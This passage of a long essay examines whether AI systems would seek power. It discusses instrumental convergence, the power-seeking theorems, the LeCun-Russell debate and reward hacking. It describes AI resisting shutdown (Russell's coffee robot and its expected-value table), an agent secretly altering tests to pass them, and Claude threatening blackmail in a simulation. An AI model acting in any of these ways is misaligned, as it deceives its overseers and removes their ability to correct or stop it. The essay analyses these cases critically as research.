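His model has two stages. In the first, two states disagree about which of two deals to adopt. Both prefer either deal to none, but each holds out for its favourite, hoping the other will give in. While they wait, both suffer the effects of having no deal, such as tariffs on each other's goods. Once one gives in, they enter the second stage, a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each is tempted to cheat on the deal but the threat of permanent retaliation deters them.

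Patience helps in the second stage for the reason in the table, but in the first it makes both sides more stubborn. If a deal will last for decades, a state that cares about those decades has much to gain from better terms and loses little by giving in next month instead of today. Fearon's average delay is inversely proportional to the rate at which the states discount the future. In one of his examples, they discount it by 10% a year, and the average wait in the slowest case is one year. If they discounted it by only 1% a year, the same formula would give ten years. Both sides would suffer from having no deal for all that time, and on average neither would end up better off than if it had accepted the other's terms at the start.

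Fearon thinks this may explain the early arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union better than the usual view that states should have little trouble cooperating if they care about the future and can monitor each other. He also points out that researchers tend to study serious negotiations, which states mostly begin when they already expect to be able to enforce a deal. This makes cheating look like less of an obstacle than it is, because the states that feared it most never negotiated.

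The conclusion depends heavily on there being only two possible deals. If the sides can propose any compromise and know exactly what the other values, standard bargaining models predict that they will agree at once, however patient they are. If each is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, some models predict long delays and others don't. Delay also doesn't have to involve violence, and ten years of tariffs harm people much less than ten years of war. But the model also applies to states trying to settle a costly conflict after it has started. So Fearon gives a reason to doubt that long-lived minds would settle their disputes easily, but doesn't show that they would fight over them.

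### Rulers who die and regimes that might not

Death also limits how long any one person can do harm. A tyrant whom nobody dares to overthrow will still die, and his successor may be different.

To measure how much difference a ruler's death makes, *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) compared economic growth in the five years before and after the deaths of 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. The timing of these deaths was close to random, whereas other changes of leader may be caused by a crisis that also affects growth.

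Growth changed more than chance would explain. They estimate that a leader who is better by one standard deviation, a moderately large difference, raises annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. The effect appeared after the deaths of autocrats but not of democratic leaders, which suggests that individual leaders matter most where their power has few limits. Among autocrats, the effect was particularly strong in countries without political parties, though that group had only nine leaders.

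China's economy grew by 1.7% a year on average under Mao Zedong, and by 5.9% a year after he died in 1976. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. His successor moved towards free markets, multiparty elections and peace with the country's insurgents. But *Leader Value Added*, a later World Bank paper, points out that Jones and Olken's result shows that leaders matter in general but gives little evidence of what any particular leader contributed.

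The evidence about violence is weaker. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars or civil conflicts after leaders died, although they warn that wars are so rare that their test could have missed a change. They also mention Ayatollah Khomeini, whose strictly religious view of Iran's war with Iraq supposedly prevented peace talks for years. However, Iran accepted a ceasefire in 1988, the year before he died, so even in that case his death didn't end the fighting.

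Assassination attempts provide another natural experiment, because luck often decides whether a bullet hits. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007) compared successful attempts on leaders' lives with failed ones. According to Reason's *Kill Joy* (2008), the study covered 298 attempts between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. A move towards democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. The published version (2009) adds that assassinations affect the intensity of small-scale conflicts. An autocrat's death can evidently help a country move towards democracy, though in most cases it doesn't.

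Death does not reliably improve government. In the 2005 study, the average change in growth after a leader died was almost exactly zero, because some countries lost a bad leader and others a good one. But death does prevent any ruler from staying in power forever. Suppose, with invented figures, that one ruler in twenty is murderous and that every ruler lasts twenty years. Over a long history, people would live under a murderous ruler about 5% of the time, and each such period would end. If the first ruler instead stayed forever, there would be a 5% chance that the murder never stopped. The expected share of time under murderous rule is the same in both cases, but people can recover only if rulers are replaced.

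The comparison is probably too favorable to permanent rule, because it depends on the assumption that chance decides which rulers become permanent. A ruler willing to kill rivals may be more likely than a gentle one to gain permanent power.

Until now, dynasties have had to rely on heirs and soldiers, who may not want what the founder wanted. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, could remove this limit. They claim that such AI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values perfectly, and to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently for millions of years, perhaps even trillions. A dictator could then leave his ideology to AI systems that held exactly the goals he gave them, instead of trusting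 his son to believe in it. If those systems also did the work of the police and the army, his regime would not depend on human soldiers who could change sides.

This is a claim about what would be possible, and it depends on AI systems that keep their goals and can defeat every challenger. If developers cannot make an AI system pursue the goals they intend, a dictator might fail too, and the regime that lasted might then serve goals that nobody chose. Such a regime could also preserve good values, for example through a constitution that protected people for a million years. But its founders would need to get those values right at the start, because a ruler's death would no longer give anyone a chance to correct them.

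## Why do some researchers expect machines to have no wish to dominate?

Some researchers think that no machine would wish to dominate anyone of its own accord, though they accept that people could misuse machines. For example, a dictator could leave behind AI systems that kept his regime going after his death. Those systems would want nothing for themselves, and would do harm because he had given them harmful goals.

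### The argument from evolution

The argument that LeCun and Zador make in Scientific American has three steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to gain knowledge and skills and use them to pursue a goal. It supplies the means and not the goal, so being clever doesn't make an animal want to rule, any more than having horns does.
2. Animals try to survive because natural selection built that goal into them. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence also helped individuals to gain rank and have more offspring, which is why people assume that intelligence and the wish to dominate go together.
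3. AI systems did not go through natural selection. They never needed a survival instinct, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

LeCun and Zador conclude that even a sentient AI would have no reason to take over the world. Part of their argument draws on other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear dominance hierarchy, whereas the males often fight because only the strongest get to mate. Intelligence alone is unlikely to explain that difference between the sexes.

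The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar point about people. In a passage that the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes in an essay for Human Progress, Pinker denies that intelligent agents must become "ruthless conquistadors", because we already know of an advanced intelligence that evolved without this defect: "They're called women." This is a good counterexample to the idea that intelligence always brings a lust for conquest. It is much weaker evidence that a machine would let people switch it off, because, as Boudry points out, women have an instinct for self-preservation and don't let others tamper with their goals.

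The three steps are plausible, but in their article LeCun and Zador don't address the possibility Carlsmith raised, that an agent might seek power as a means to other goals. Critics brought this up when LeCun posted the article on Facebook.

### The 2019 debate

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the argument that followed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered with a model of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee and which disables a person who might switch it off. He stressed that the robot needs no hatred or survival instinct to do this.

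LeCun thought that any motive a robot might have to protect itself as a means to an end would be weak and temporary. A robot sent to fetch coffee would have no reason to stay switched on once it had delivered the coffee. He also said that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and incompetent to leave themselves no way of adding new ones. He added that if the safeguards failed, people could attack the machine physically or build a second machine solely to stop it.

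Zador added that killing people is a poor strategy for a robot because the survivors would retaliate. A robot powerful enough to ignore retaliation, he said, could do something gentler, such as put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid. He seems right, because people couldn't stop such a robot if it later did something worse.

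LeCun and Russell also disagreed about what to learn from Facebook, where LeCun worked. LeCun said that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He thought this showed that people notice bad objectives and correct them, while Russell thought it showed that capable people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of users. Both readings are reasonable, but Facebook's system could not resist the correction, so the example provides little evidence about a machine that could.

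The two sides ended closer together than they began. Zador agreed that value alignment, the problem of giving machines objectives that match human values, is important and unsolved. LeCun suggested they could all agree that nobody can foresee every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to change a machine's objectives when harm appears. Russell acknowledged that Facebook had fortunately managed to reset its own objectives. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who was in effect the moderator, agreed with LeCun that people can shape a machine's objectives more directly than another person's, and that the *Terminator* films give the wrong picture of the danger.

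They still disagreed about how likely people are to accidentally build a machine that has bad objectives no one can change and enough power to threaten humanity. Bengio warned that more powerful agents can more easily exploit gaps in their rules and do more damage when they do, leaving less time to react. He suspected that a 99.9% chance of solving the alignment problem would satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell. He also worried that one careless or greedy person might release a dangerous system even if everyone else knew how to build a safe one.

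By this stage LeCun was relying mainly on designers' competence and much less on the absence of evolved drives. He also argued that essentially no AI system was yet autonomous, because developers trained each one in advance and it couldn't invent new strategies in the real world while carrying out its task. That was a fair description in 2019, but it doesn't fit agents that now plan and carry out long tasks on computers.

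In a later interview on the Lex Fridman podcast, LeCun repeated that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. He added that AI will improve gradually, so people will have time to develop safeguards, much as engineers took decades to make jet engines safe. Koçak and colleagues compared his reasoning in the interview with that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic. Using language models, they traced the disagreement to whether people can control advanced AI at all, rather than whether it would have drives of its own.

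The argument from missing drives is less common among optimists than its fame suggests. Six chains of reasoning used it, while Koçak and colleagues counted 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk in the September 2026 revision of their study. Ten speakers relied instead on the claim that there is no credible route to superintelligence in the near future, and eight on the claim that the real danger is human misuse. However, the argument was the most common one among optimists who discussed whether people can engineer an AI's motives and keep it under control, appearing in six of 29 chains. One speaker on the pessimistic side accepted its main premise, that AI need not have the instincts of evolved minds, but concluded that self-preservation would then depend on how people design AI, which makes it a risk to manage.

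### Values that come from staying alive

Heylighen, who works at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, grounds the argument in biology. He traces all values to *autopoiesis*, the process by which a living thing continuously produces and maintains its own body. A cell must constantly take in food, rebuild its proteins and membranes, and get rid of waste, or it dies.

A river, like an organism, depends on a constant flow, but it does nothing to replenish itself when it runs dry in a drought, whereas a thirsty animal goes looking for water. Heylighen thinks the difference between good and bad begins with organisms maintaining themselves in this way, because some things help them to keep going and others threaten them. Even a bacterium changes direction when the concentration of food around it falls. More complex animals evolved senses, feelings and eventually the ability to imagine future dangers,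 all of which help them to keep themselves going.

An AI system doesn't produce its own parts. Staff and equipment at a data centre supply its electricity and remove its waste heat, and Heylighen says that if the power failed, the system would stop without trying to restore the supply. Its function is to produce something for others, such as an answer to a question. A user sets its task, and the system at most chooses subgoals. People keep the AI systems they find useful, which favours submissive systems over domineering ones. Heylighen sees nothing in AI training that would produce the rivalry found among animals.

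This explains well why an AI system need not value its own survival for its own sake, but a user can give it a goal that depends on its survival. For example, a hospital might ask an AI agent to keep the appointment system online during a storm, when the agent runs on the same computers. Keeping those computers powered is then part of its job. If it diverts electricity from a ward to do so, its lack of fear of being switched off doesn't help the patients. Having no self to preserve removes one motive for harmful acts, but other motives can lead to the same acts.

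Heylighen does not expect AI to rebel, but he accepts that a system could do harm while trying to help. He imagines one that learns its user is about to be fired, finds incriminating information about the boss and uses it as blackmail. He thinks developers can prevent such obvious wrongs by training systems to reject unethical steps, though he admits that people may find ways around the training. He also accepts that criminals may ask AI for help with bombs or break-ins, and that systems trained to please their users have encouraged delusions in vulnerable people, some of whom became psychotic or killed themselves.

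### Values absorbed from human writing

Heylighen also argues that language models learn human values along with human knowledge. If someone asks a model to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is", it is far more likely to add "morally wrong" than "a type of motor sport", because that is how people write about killing.

Heylighen applies this to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a superintelligent machine that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and turns everything into paperclips, including people. He argues that a language model asked to maximise paperclip production would suggest machinery and materials. It would never suggest human flesh, in his view, even if a new technique could turn flesh into paperclips, because nothing in its training makes the idea a plausible next step.

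This conflicts with the first step of LeCun and Zador's argument, that intelligence supplies only means. If that is true, people can combine intelligence with any goal, good or terrible. Bostrom calls this independence of intelligence and goals the *orthogonality thesis*, and uses it to argue that AI may be dangerous. Heylighen denies that it applies to language models. The optimists therefore disagree about why machines would be safe. LeCun and Zador trust people to choose good goals for an intelligence that has none, while Heylighen thinks a model can't become intelligent without absorbing values.

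Novels, court records and history books describe murder and theft in detail, although Heylighen thinks that the texts models learn from are very unlikely to contain plans for either. In a thriller, the most plausible next event may be a killing. Boudry uses this point to explain a simulation in which Anthropic's Claude, acting as an email assistant that was about to be replaced, threatened to reveal an executive's affair. He argues that the contrived scenario set up a story of office intrigue, which Claude continued without any wish to survive.

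That may correctly explain Claude's behaviour, but it undermines the idea that plausible text is safe text. Continuing text plausibly protects people only when a reader would expect decent behaviour next. A threatening email written as part of a story still reaches a real person if somebody has connected the model to a real email account. Boudry acknowledges this, and says it is reason enough not to give today's agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts.

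### Can an agent care about only one thing?

Heylighen also argues that a single-minded maximiser could not work. His argument relies on the *frame problem*, the impossibility of examining every step that might matter before acting. In chess, a player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and he takes a game to last about 60 turns. The number of possible sequences is

30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Ordinary language is worse. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, different forms. No computer could evaluate them all, however fast it was.

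An intelligent agent must ignore almost everything, and Heylighen thinks values make this possible by directing its attention to what matters. Humans have many values, which often conflict and so limit one another. We eat freely when hungry and remember our diets when less hungry. An agent that cared only about paperclips would lack this guidance. To remove every obstacle to paperclip production, it would have to think about hurricanes, termites, nesting birds and everything else that could go wrong. Its remedies would also cause further problems. For example, replacing wood with metal would stop termites, but the metal could rust.

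Heylighen is right that no agent can maximise anything perfectly in an open world, but an agent can be dangerous without doing so. A burglar can cut the wires of the alarm in front of him without first listing every possible obstacle. AlphaZero plays chess better than any human while pursuing nothing except a win, and it does so without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves, because it learned in training which moves deserve attention. An agent needs some way to tell what is relevant, but it can learn that from a single goal, without any moral values.

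Heylighen could reply that chess has fixed rules and a small board. The systems that now handle the widest range of everyday tasks learned mainly from human writing, so they acquired human values along with their sense of what is relevant. This is a good reason to doubt that current methods will produce a machine fixated on making paperclips. But it doesn't make such scenarios "astronomically implausible", as he claims, because an agent that can't examine every option can still find a harmful one that works.

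### Two meanings of "goal"

Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that people fear AI partly because they use the word "goal" for two different things. An evolved creature's goals are lasting drives that it brings to every situation, and they belong to a coherent self with a deep impulse to stay alive. Software's goals are narrow targets that apply only in a particular context, and the software has no self to protect.

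Boudry makes the same distinction about deception. A moth with misleading wing patterns benefits from fooling predators because its genes are more likely to spread. A chatbot that misleads a user gets no comparable benefit, since its future copying doesn't depend on whether the lie succeeds. He therefore says that the chatbot produces only the appearance of deception. This distinction helps predict a chatbot's behavior, since a system without lasting interests is less likely to pursue a long plot against its user, but it matters much less to someone who loses his savings after believing a chatbot.

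In his Human Progress essay, Boudry gives the example of a chess program, which doesn't resist being switched off just before checkmate even though it can't win once it is off. But an ordinary chess program can only choose moves on the board, and it has no information about being switched off. The lack of resistance could result from the kind of goal it has or from having no way to resist. A fairer test would use an agent that could read a message about its own shutdown and had access to the computer it ran on.

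Boudry recommends giving AI conditional, time-limited goals, so that a system pursues a task only while it is running and always subject to new instructions. Designers could also add a rule that any resistance to shutdown reduces the system's reward to zero. These precautions are sensible, but Boudry, like LeCun, is now describing what designers ought to do. An agent might obey the rule against resisting shutdown and still hide a mistake so that nobody thinks of shutting it down. A time limit also doesn't prevent harm before the deadline. For example, a courier with ten minutes to deliver a parcel may drive through a red light without any lasting ambitions.

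Software's goals may also be becoming less narrow. A reader who commented on Boudry's essay pointed out that chatbots have given way to agents that pursue goals for an hour or so, and that a longer-running system caused the recent attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Boudry compares human control of AI to domestication, and thinks real drives would require something more, such as AI systems escaping that control and evolving on their own. However, an agent can do harm during a weekend-long task without having lifelong drives.

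### What changes when developers reward success

According to Heylighen, a language model chooses each step because it is plausible in context, and the final goal does not ultimately determine the steps. This reasonably describes a model trained mainly to predict text. But developers also train agents by having them attempt long tasks, such as repairing a computer program, and rewarding success. Heylighen himself describes reinforcement as a kind of selection. When developers reward only the final result, that result begins to determine the steps.

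Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent has to make a faulty program pass a set of automatic tests. Because of what it learned from human writing, it tries an honest repair 99% of the time and secretly alters the tests 1% of the time. Honest repairs succeed in one attempt out of five, whereas altering the tests always succeeds. Suppose also that each round of training changes the frequency of each method in proportion to its success. If *p* is the share of attempts in which the agent cheats, the share in the next round is

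*p* / (*p* + 0.2 × (1 − *p*))

| Rounds of training | Share of attempts in which the agent cheats |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 4 | 86% |

The agent started with the habits of honest programmers and ended up cheating most of the time, without acquiring any fear, pride or wish to rule. Real training is more gradual and complicated, but it also reinforces cheating whenever cheating earns the reward more reliably than honest work.

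This is reward hacking. Heylighen expects more of it the harder developers push a system to maximise one measure, and he gives this as a reason not to impose such a measure on a language model. But developers impose a mild form of such a measure when they reward an agent only for completing its task, and they do so because it makes agents better at their work.

In his account, reward still has some limits, because training can strengthen only what an agent tries. If human writing makes the idea of turning people into paperclips so unlikely that the agent never attempts it, no reward can make it more common. Learning from human writing which actions are plausible should therefore protect better against bizarre plans than against ordinary shortcuts, such as falsifying a result, which people often write about and commit. Developers can also penalise the cheating they notice.

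Even that protection is incomplete, because an agent can do something bizarre through a series of ordinary steps. System administrators look up passwords, log in to computers and copy files every day, but together these steps can amount to breaking in and stealing data.

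## Can a goal alone lead an agent to do harm?

LeCun, Zador and Heylighen all think that a machine without evolved drives would have no reason of its own to protect itself or push people aside. The main argument against them is that almost any goal would give a machine such a reason. Omohundro made an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which warns that AI systems with harmless goals may still behave harmfully unless people design them carefully.

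Omohundro starts with a system that pursues goals and is advanced enough to examine and change its own workings. He argues that such a system will try to improve itself, since a better system achieves more of its goals. It will also make its goals precise by turning them into a *utility function*, a rule that gives every outcome a score. He concludes that almost all such systems will guard their utility functions against change, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources, though a few exceptional ones would want to change their utility functions.

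He calls these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will appear unless something counteracts them. The word is confusing because, as Bostrom complains, it suggests an inner urge that people sometimes resist with willpower. Most people fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with other things they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

### Bostrom's two theses

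Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, divides the argument into two parts. The first is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence could in principle serve more or less any final goal. Heylighen rejects this thesis for language models. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends.

Even a very intelligent machine that learned what is right might not want to do it. The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without a desire, and if he was right, learning moral facts would not give a machine new goals. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if some moral truths motivate everyone who understands them, a machine might plan brilliantly without understanding them, or have another desire strong enough to override that motivation. Bostrom accepts a few exceptions. For example, a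 very simple system couldn't hold complicated goals, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to become unintelligent might not remain intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people will probably build. Even if Heylighen is right that language models absorb human values, the thesis would still be true of other machines. He also claims that no single-minded maximiser could work, because it couldn't tell what to ignore. If he were right about that, some of Bostrom's combinations of intelligence and goals would be impossible. But the thesis seems sound as an account of what is possible in principle.

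The second part is the instrumental convergence thesis. It has three premises:

1. The agent has a final goal that extends some way into the future.
2. Certain things would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations.
3. The agent is intelligent enough to recognise this and acts on it.

Bostrom concludes that many intelligent agents will probably try to survive, keep the same final goals, reason better, improve their technology and gain more resources. For example, a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if it keeps running, if nobody gives it a different goal and if it has more computers.

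None of these premises involves hatred, hunger or fear. Bostrom says that designers might build an agent that places no final value on its own survival, but that it would still often have reason to survive in order to pursue its goal. He also thinks that survival in the human sense might matter little for software. A program that can copy itself loses nothing important when one copy stops, as long as another copy with the same goal keeps running.

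He also admits that none of these means is always worth having. An agent with reliable advisers may not need to be clever. Intelligence can also stop being useful, as with the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. An agent might change its goals so that others could trust its promises. If rivals of similar strength already hold all the resources, trying to get more may not be worthwhile.

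A modest goal doesn't guarantee modest behaviour either. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using more resources to check that there really are 32. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the agent has no reason to stop if checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do. Those are strong assumptions, and a designer could make the agent stop by having it place even a tiny value on leaving things alone.

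### The coffee robot in numbers

The simplest example of how a goal alone could lead an agent to do harm is Russell's coffee robot, which disables anyone who might switch it off. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the robot crossing a road. It waits for a truck to pass because a smashed robot can't fetch coffee. Everyone would welcome that caution, but the same reasoning applies when someone tries to switch the robot off, since it couldn't fetch coffee then either.

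Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot values success at 1 and failure at 0. There is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off before it succeeds, and otherwise it will certainly succeed. It can prevent the shutdown, but this reduces the value of the outcome by 0.01, perhaps because it takes a little time. A designer can also add a penalty for preventing the shutdown.

| The robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
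|---|---|---|
| Accept the risk of shutdown | 0.9 × 1 | 0.90 |
| Prevent shutdown, no penalty | 1 − 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Prevent shutdown, penalty of 0.05 | 1 − 0.01 − 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Prevent shutdown, penalty of 0.10 | 1 − 0.01 − 0.10 | 0.89 |

Without a penalty, the robot prevents the shutdown. Any penalty above 0.09 reverses its choice. More generally, it prevents the shutdown if

*p* × *V* > *c* + *d*

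where *p* is the chance of shutdown, *V* is the value of success, *c* is the cost of preventing shutdown and *d* is the penalty. If the robot values nothing except coffee, *d* is zero, and it will interfere whenever the chance of shutdown is above 1%. Nothing in the calculation changes if preventing the shutdown means locking its owner in the cellar. His suffering counts only if the robot gives it some weight.

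A goal alone can therefore lead to harm, but only in an agent that values little else. If the agent has other values, the result depends on their relative weights, so a penalty that works for one task may fail for another. A penalty of 0.10 stops the robot when success is worth 1. If success were worth 100, a 10% chance of shutdown would lower the robot's expected reward by 10, and the same penalty would be too small to stop it. Boudry's suggested rule, that any resistance to shutdown reduces the reward to zero, avoids this problem because the penalty grows with the value of the goal. But the rule works only if the robot adopts it as a value and recognises what it is doing as resistance.

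LeCun objects that the motive disappears once the robot has delivered the coffee. This also fits the formula, since the robot then has nothing left to gain. The objection is much less reassuring about tasks that take years, such as running a power station.

### Power is useful

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that people conflate three claims. The weakest is that power would help agents with many different goals. A stronger one is that such agents will probably seek power. The strongest is that they will seek so much power that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded. Thorstad uses himself to illustrate the difference. Money is useful to him and he hopes his employer will pay him every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, and he doesn't want to rule the world.

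The weakest claim is also the best supported. Tarsney (2025) states it mathematically in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He describes an agent's position by the set of outcomes it could bring about and the probability with which it could achieve each one. In his simplest sense, an agent gains power if it can do everything it could do before and something more. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, he gives it a random utility function, with no outcome favoured in advance. He then proves that if one of two positions is more powerful in this sense, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the larger set of outcomes extends the smaller one in every direction, as extra money or electricity roughly might, the agent is almost certain to choose the larger set.

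With a little idealisation, survival and information are special cases. Staying alive takes no options away, because a living agent can produce the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. Free information takes none away either, because an agent can ignore it and act as it would have done anyway.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that results of this kind are too easy to get. Power is useful when it requires no sacrifice, but so are birthday candles, and nobody expects superintelligent machines to hoard them. Tarsney replies that his proofs also apply when gaining power does require a sacrifice, because an agent that strictly prefers the more powerful position will accept at least a small risk to reach it. This is a good reply, though it leaves open how large a risk the agent would accept.

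More importantly, Gallow argues that something useful may not be worth pursuing once an agent considers the time it would take and the risk of failing.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner's theorem, from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), is the best-known mathematical attempt to infer how an agent will behave from what is useful to it. The paper models the agent's world as a *Markov decision process*, a simplified world with a finite number of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. A policy specifies an action for every state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward, given how much the agent discounts future reward.

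They define the power of a state as the reward an agent could earn after reaching it, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state earns 0.5 on average. One that can choose freely between two states earns about 0.67, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

The theorem compares two actions that lead to separate parts of this world. If the options after the first action contain a copy of the options after the second, the first action is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the second. The copy must have the same pattern of possible moves, but not necessarily the same states. To count reward functions, Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards and shuffle them among the states in every possible way.

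For example, suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room and settle in one of two places. The three final states carry rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and only the final state affects the agent's reward. Shutdown carries the highest reward in two of the six possible arrangements, so the agent shuts down in those two and enters the room in the other four. If the room had nine places, and each final state had a different reward, the agent would avoid shutting down in 90% of the arrangements.

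The agent avoids shutdown in most cases without any fear of death, which is an important result against the view that such behaviour requires a human-like instinct. But the result depends on the strong assumptions that the agent acts optimally in a finite world with the right symmetry, and that its reward depends on which states it visits. Turner and colleagues expect later work to extend their theory from optimal policies to the ones that real systems learn. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) takes a step in that direction with a theorem about policies that fall slightly short of optimal.

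The larger problem is that counting reward functions doesn't show which one a trained system will act on. Developers choose tasks, reward some results and penalise others rather than shuffling rewards at random, and the system may learn something different from what they rewarded. If a system valued shutdown above everything else, the fact that most shuffles of its values would make it resist wouldn't affect what it does. Thorstad compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He isn't likely to harm her just because there are many more ways to harm her than to help her.

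He also shows that the count of states is easy to change. Suppose designers add a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where an agent can only count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. On this reasoning, designers could make machines safe by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because an agent would regard counting sheep as much the same as being off, then counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour.

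This seems a decisive objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but it doesn't apply to the coffee robot. The robot can't fetch coffee when it is off, so it has a reason to stay on no matter how many ways of being off the designer adds. Most tasks people give machines also require the machine to be on.

### Random desires and weak biases

Gallow's own investigation asks what a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, would do if we drew her desires at random. For any two options, he proves, she is just as likely to prefer the first as the second. When she has three or more options, or has to make several choices in a row, he finds three biases:

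- She somewhat favours options that leave less to chance. In one illustration with three options, she chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%, instead of a third each.
- In many decisions, she is more likely to keep her present desires than to change them.
- She favours options that give her more choices later.

The third bias can be strong. In one imagined game, Sia is offered ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. If she is equally likely to want each prize most, she will wait on the first day nine times out of ten.

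Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival. In another game, Sia can stay safe and end the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Since most plans begin with a round of roulette, a random Sia will probably pull the trigger, other things being equal. Killing all humans might also leave her with fewer choices, because other people constantly force decisions on us. And even if she were more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, she might be very unlikely to do either. Similarly, people asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very few say either.

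Philosophers dispute even the bias towards keeping desires. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that abandoning a goal doesn't in itself make an agent irrational. For example, a man who no longer wants to climb Everest isn't irrational to cancel his flight to Nepal. But this doesn't show that an agent would let someone else change a goal it still has.

The best reply to Gallow is that even if Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans, she may be much more likely to take some first steps than others. If she has ten equally attractive plans and nine of them begin with getting money, she is 90% likely to start by getting money. The prize game works the same way. This reply works only if money, electricity and freedom from interference are early steps in most plans, and for ambitious plans in our world they often are. Russian roulette is a poor guide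 because choosing safety in that game leaves no further choices, whereas staying alive usually keeps choices open.

Gallow also makes the disputed choice to let Sia's random desires cover how she reaches a result as well as the result itself. She might want pi calculated but dislike pausing to seize computers, and he says we shouldn't assume this possibility away. He is right that a real agent could have such preferences. But if developers reward a system mainly for results, it may come to care much less about methods, and effective methods would then have a larger advantage than in his model.

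Gallow also assumes random desires only for the sake of argument, and he says that the real dangers require empirical study. The evidence for the second claim is therefore mixed. An agent with a long-term goal has a reason to seek power when power is easy to get and necessary for the goal, but no theorem shows that most agents in most situations will decide that power is worth seeking.

### When agents would seek power by default

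Tarsney examines how much we can predict about an agent's choices without knowing what it wants. He proves that no ranking of all possible situations by power can predict, for every pair, which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. His proof uses a choice between two kinds of control. With ten possible outcomes, the first lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's chance to 25%, leaving each of the others with a chance of about 8%.

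| What the agent wants | Value of ruling one outcome out | Value of making one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Nine of the ten outcomes satisfy it | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Only one of the ten satisfies it | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An easily satisfied agent wants protection against the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Neither kind of control is the same as simply having more power. A person choosing between a secure job and a risky chance of high office faces much the same problem.

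The difficulty shrinks as power approaches the absolute. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty could get whatever it most wanted, so no agent that maximises expected utility would prefer any other position. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks that a machine with a good chance of gaining such power would be tempted to try, unless it already expected to do very well or stood to lose a great deal by trying. He thinks the argument may be of rather little use for prediction in a world like ours, where many strong agents watch one another and seeking power is dangerous.

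If he is right, a machine could be peaceful among equals and become dangerous once it had a clear lead, even if its goal stayed the same. Bostrom's example is the machine that calculates pi, which might cooperate with people as long as cooperation produced more digits.

The best reply to Tarsney is that an agent may object to the means. A system trained never to deceive or overpower people might refuse absolute power even if it could use that power to get everything else it wanted. Tarsney acknowledges this and answers that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so on balance agents may still lean towards power. But developers aren't that ignorant about their systems. They try to train in this aversion, so much depends on how often they succeed. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real systems will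 be close to random, and he isn't sure how hard it will be to align them.

One agent can also gain power without another losing it. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering pizza are all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings for everybody, so each has complete power over the pizza. One agent's gain becomes another's loss only when agents want different things and refuse to give way.

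### From some power to catastrophe

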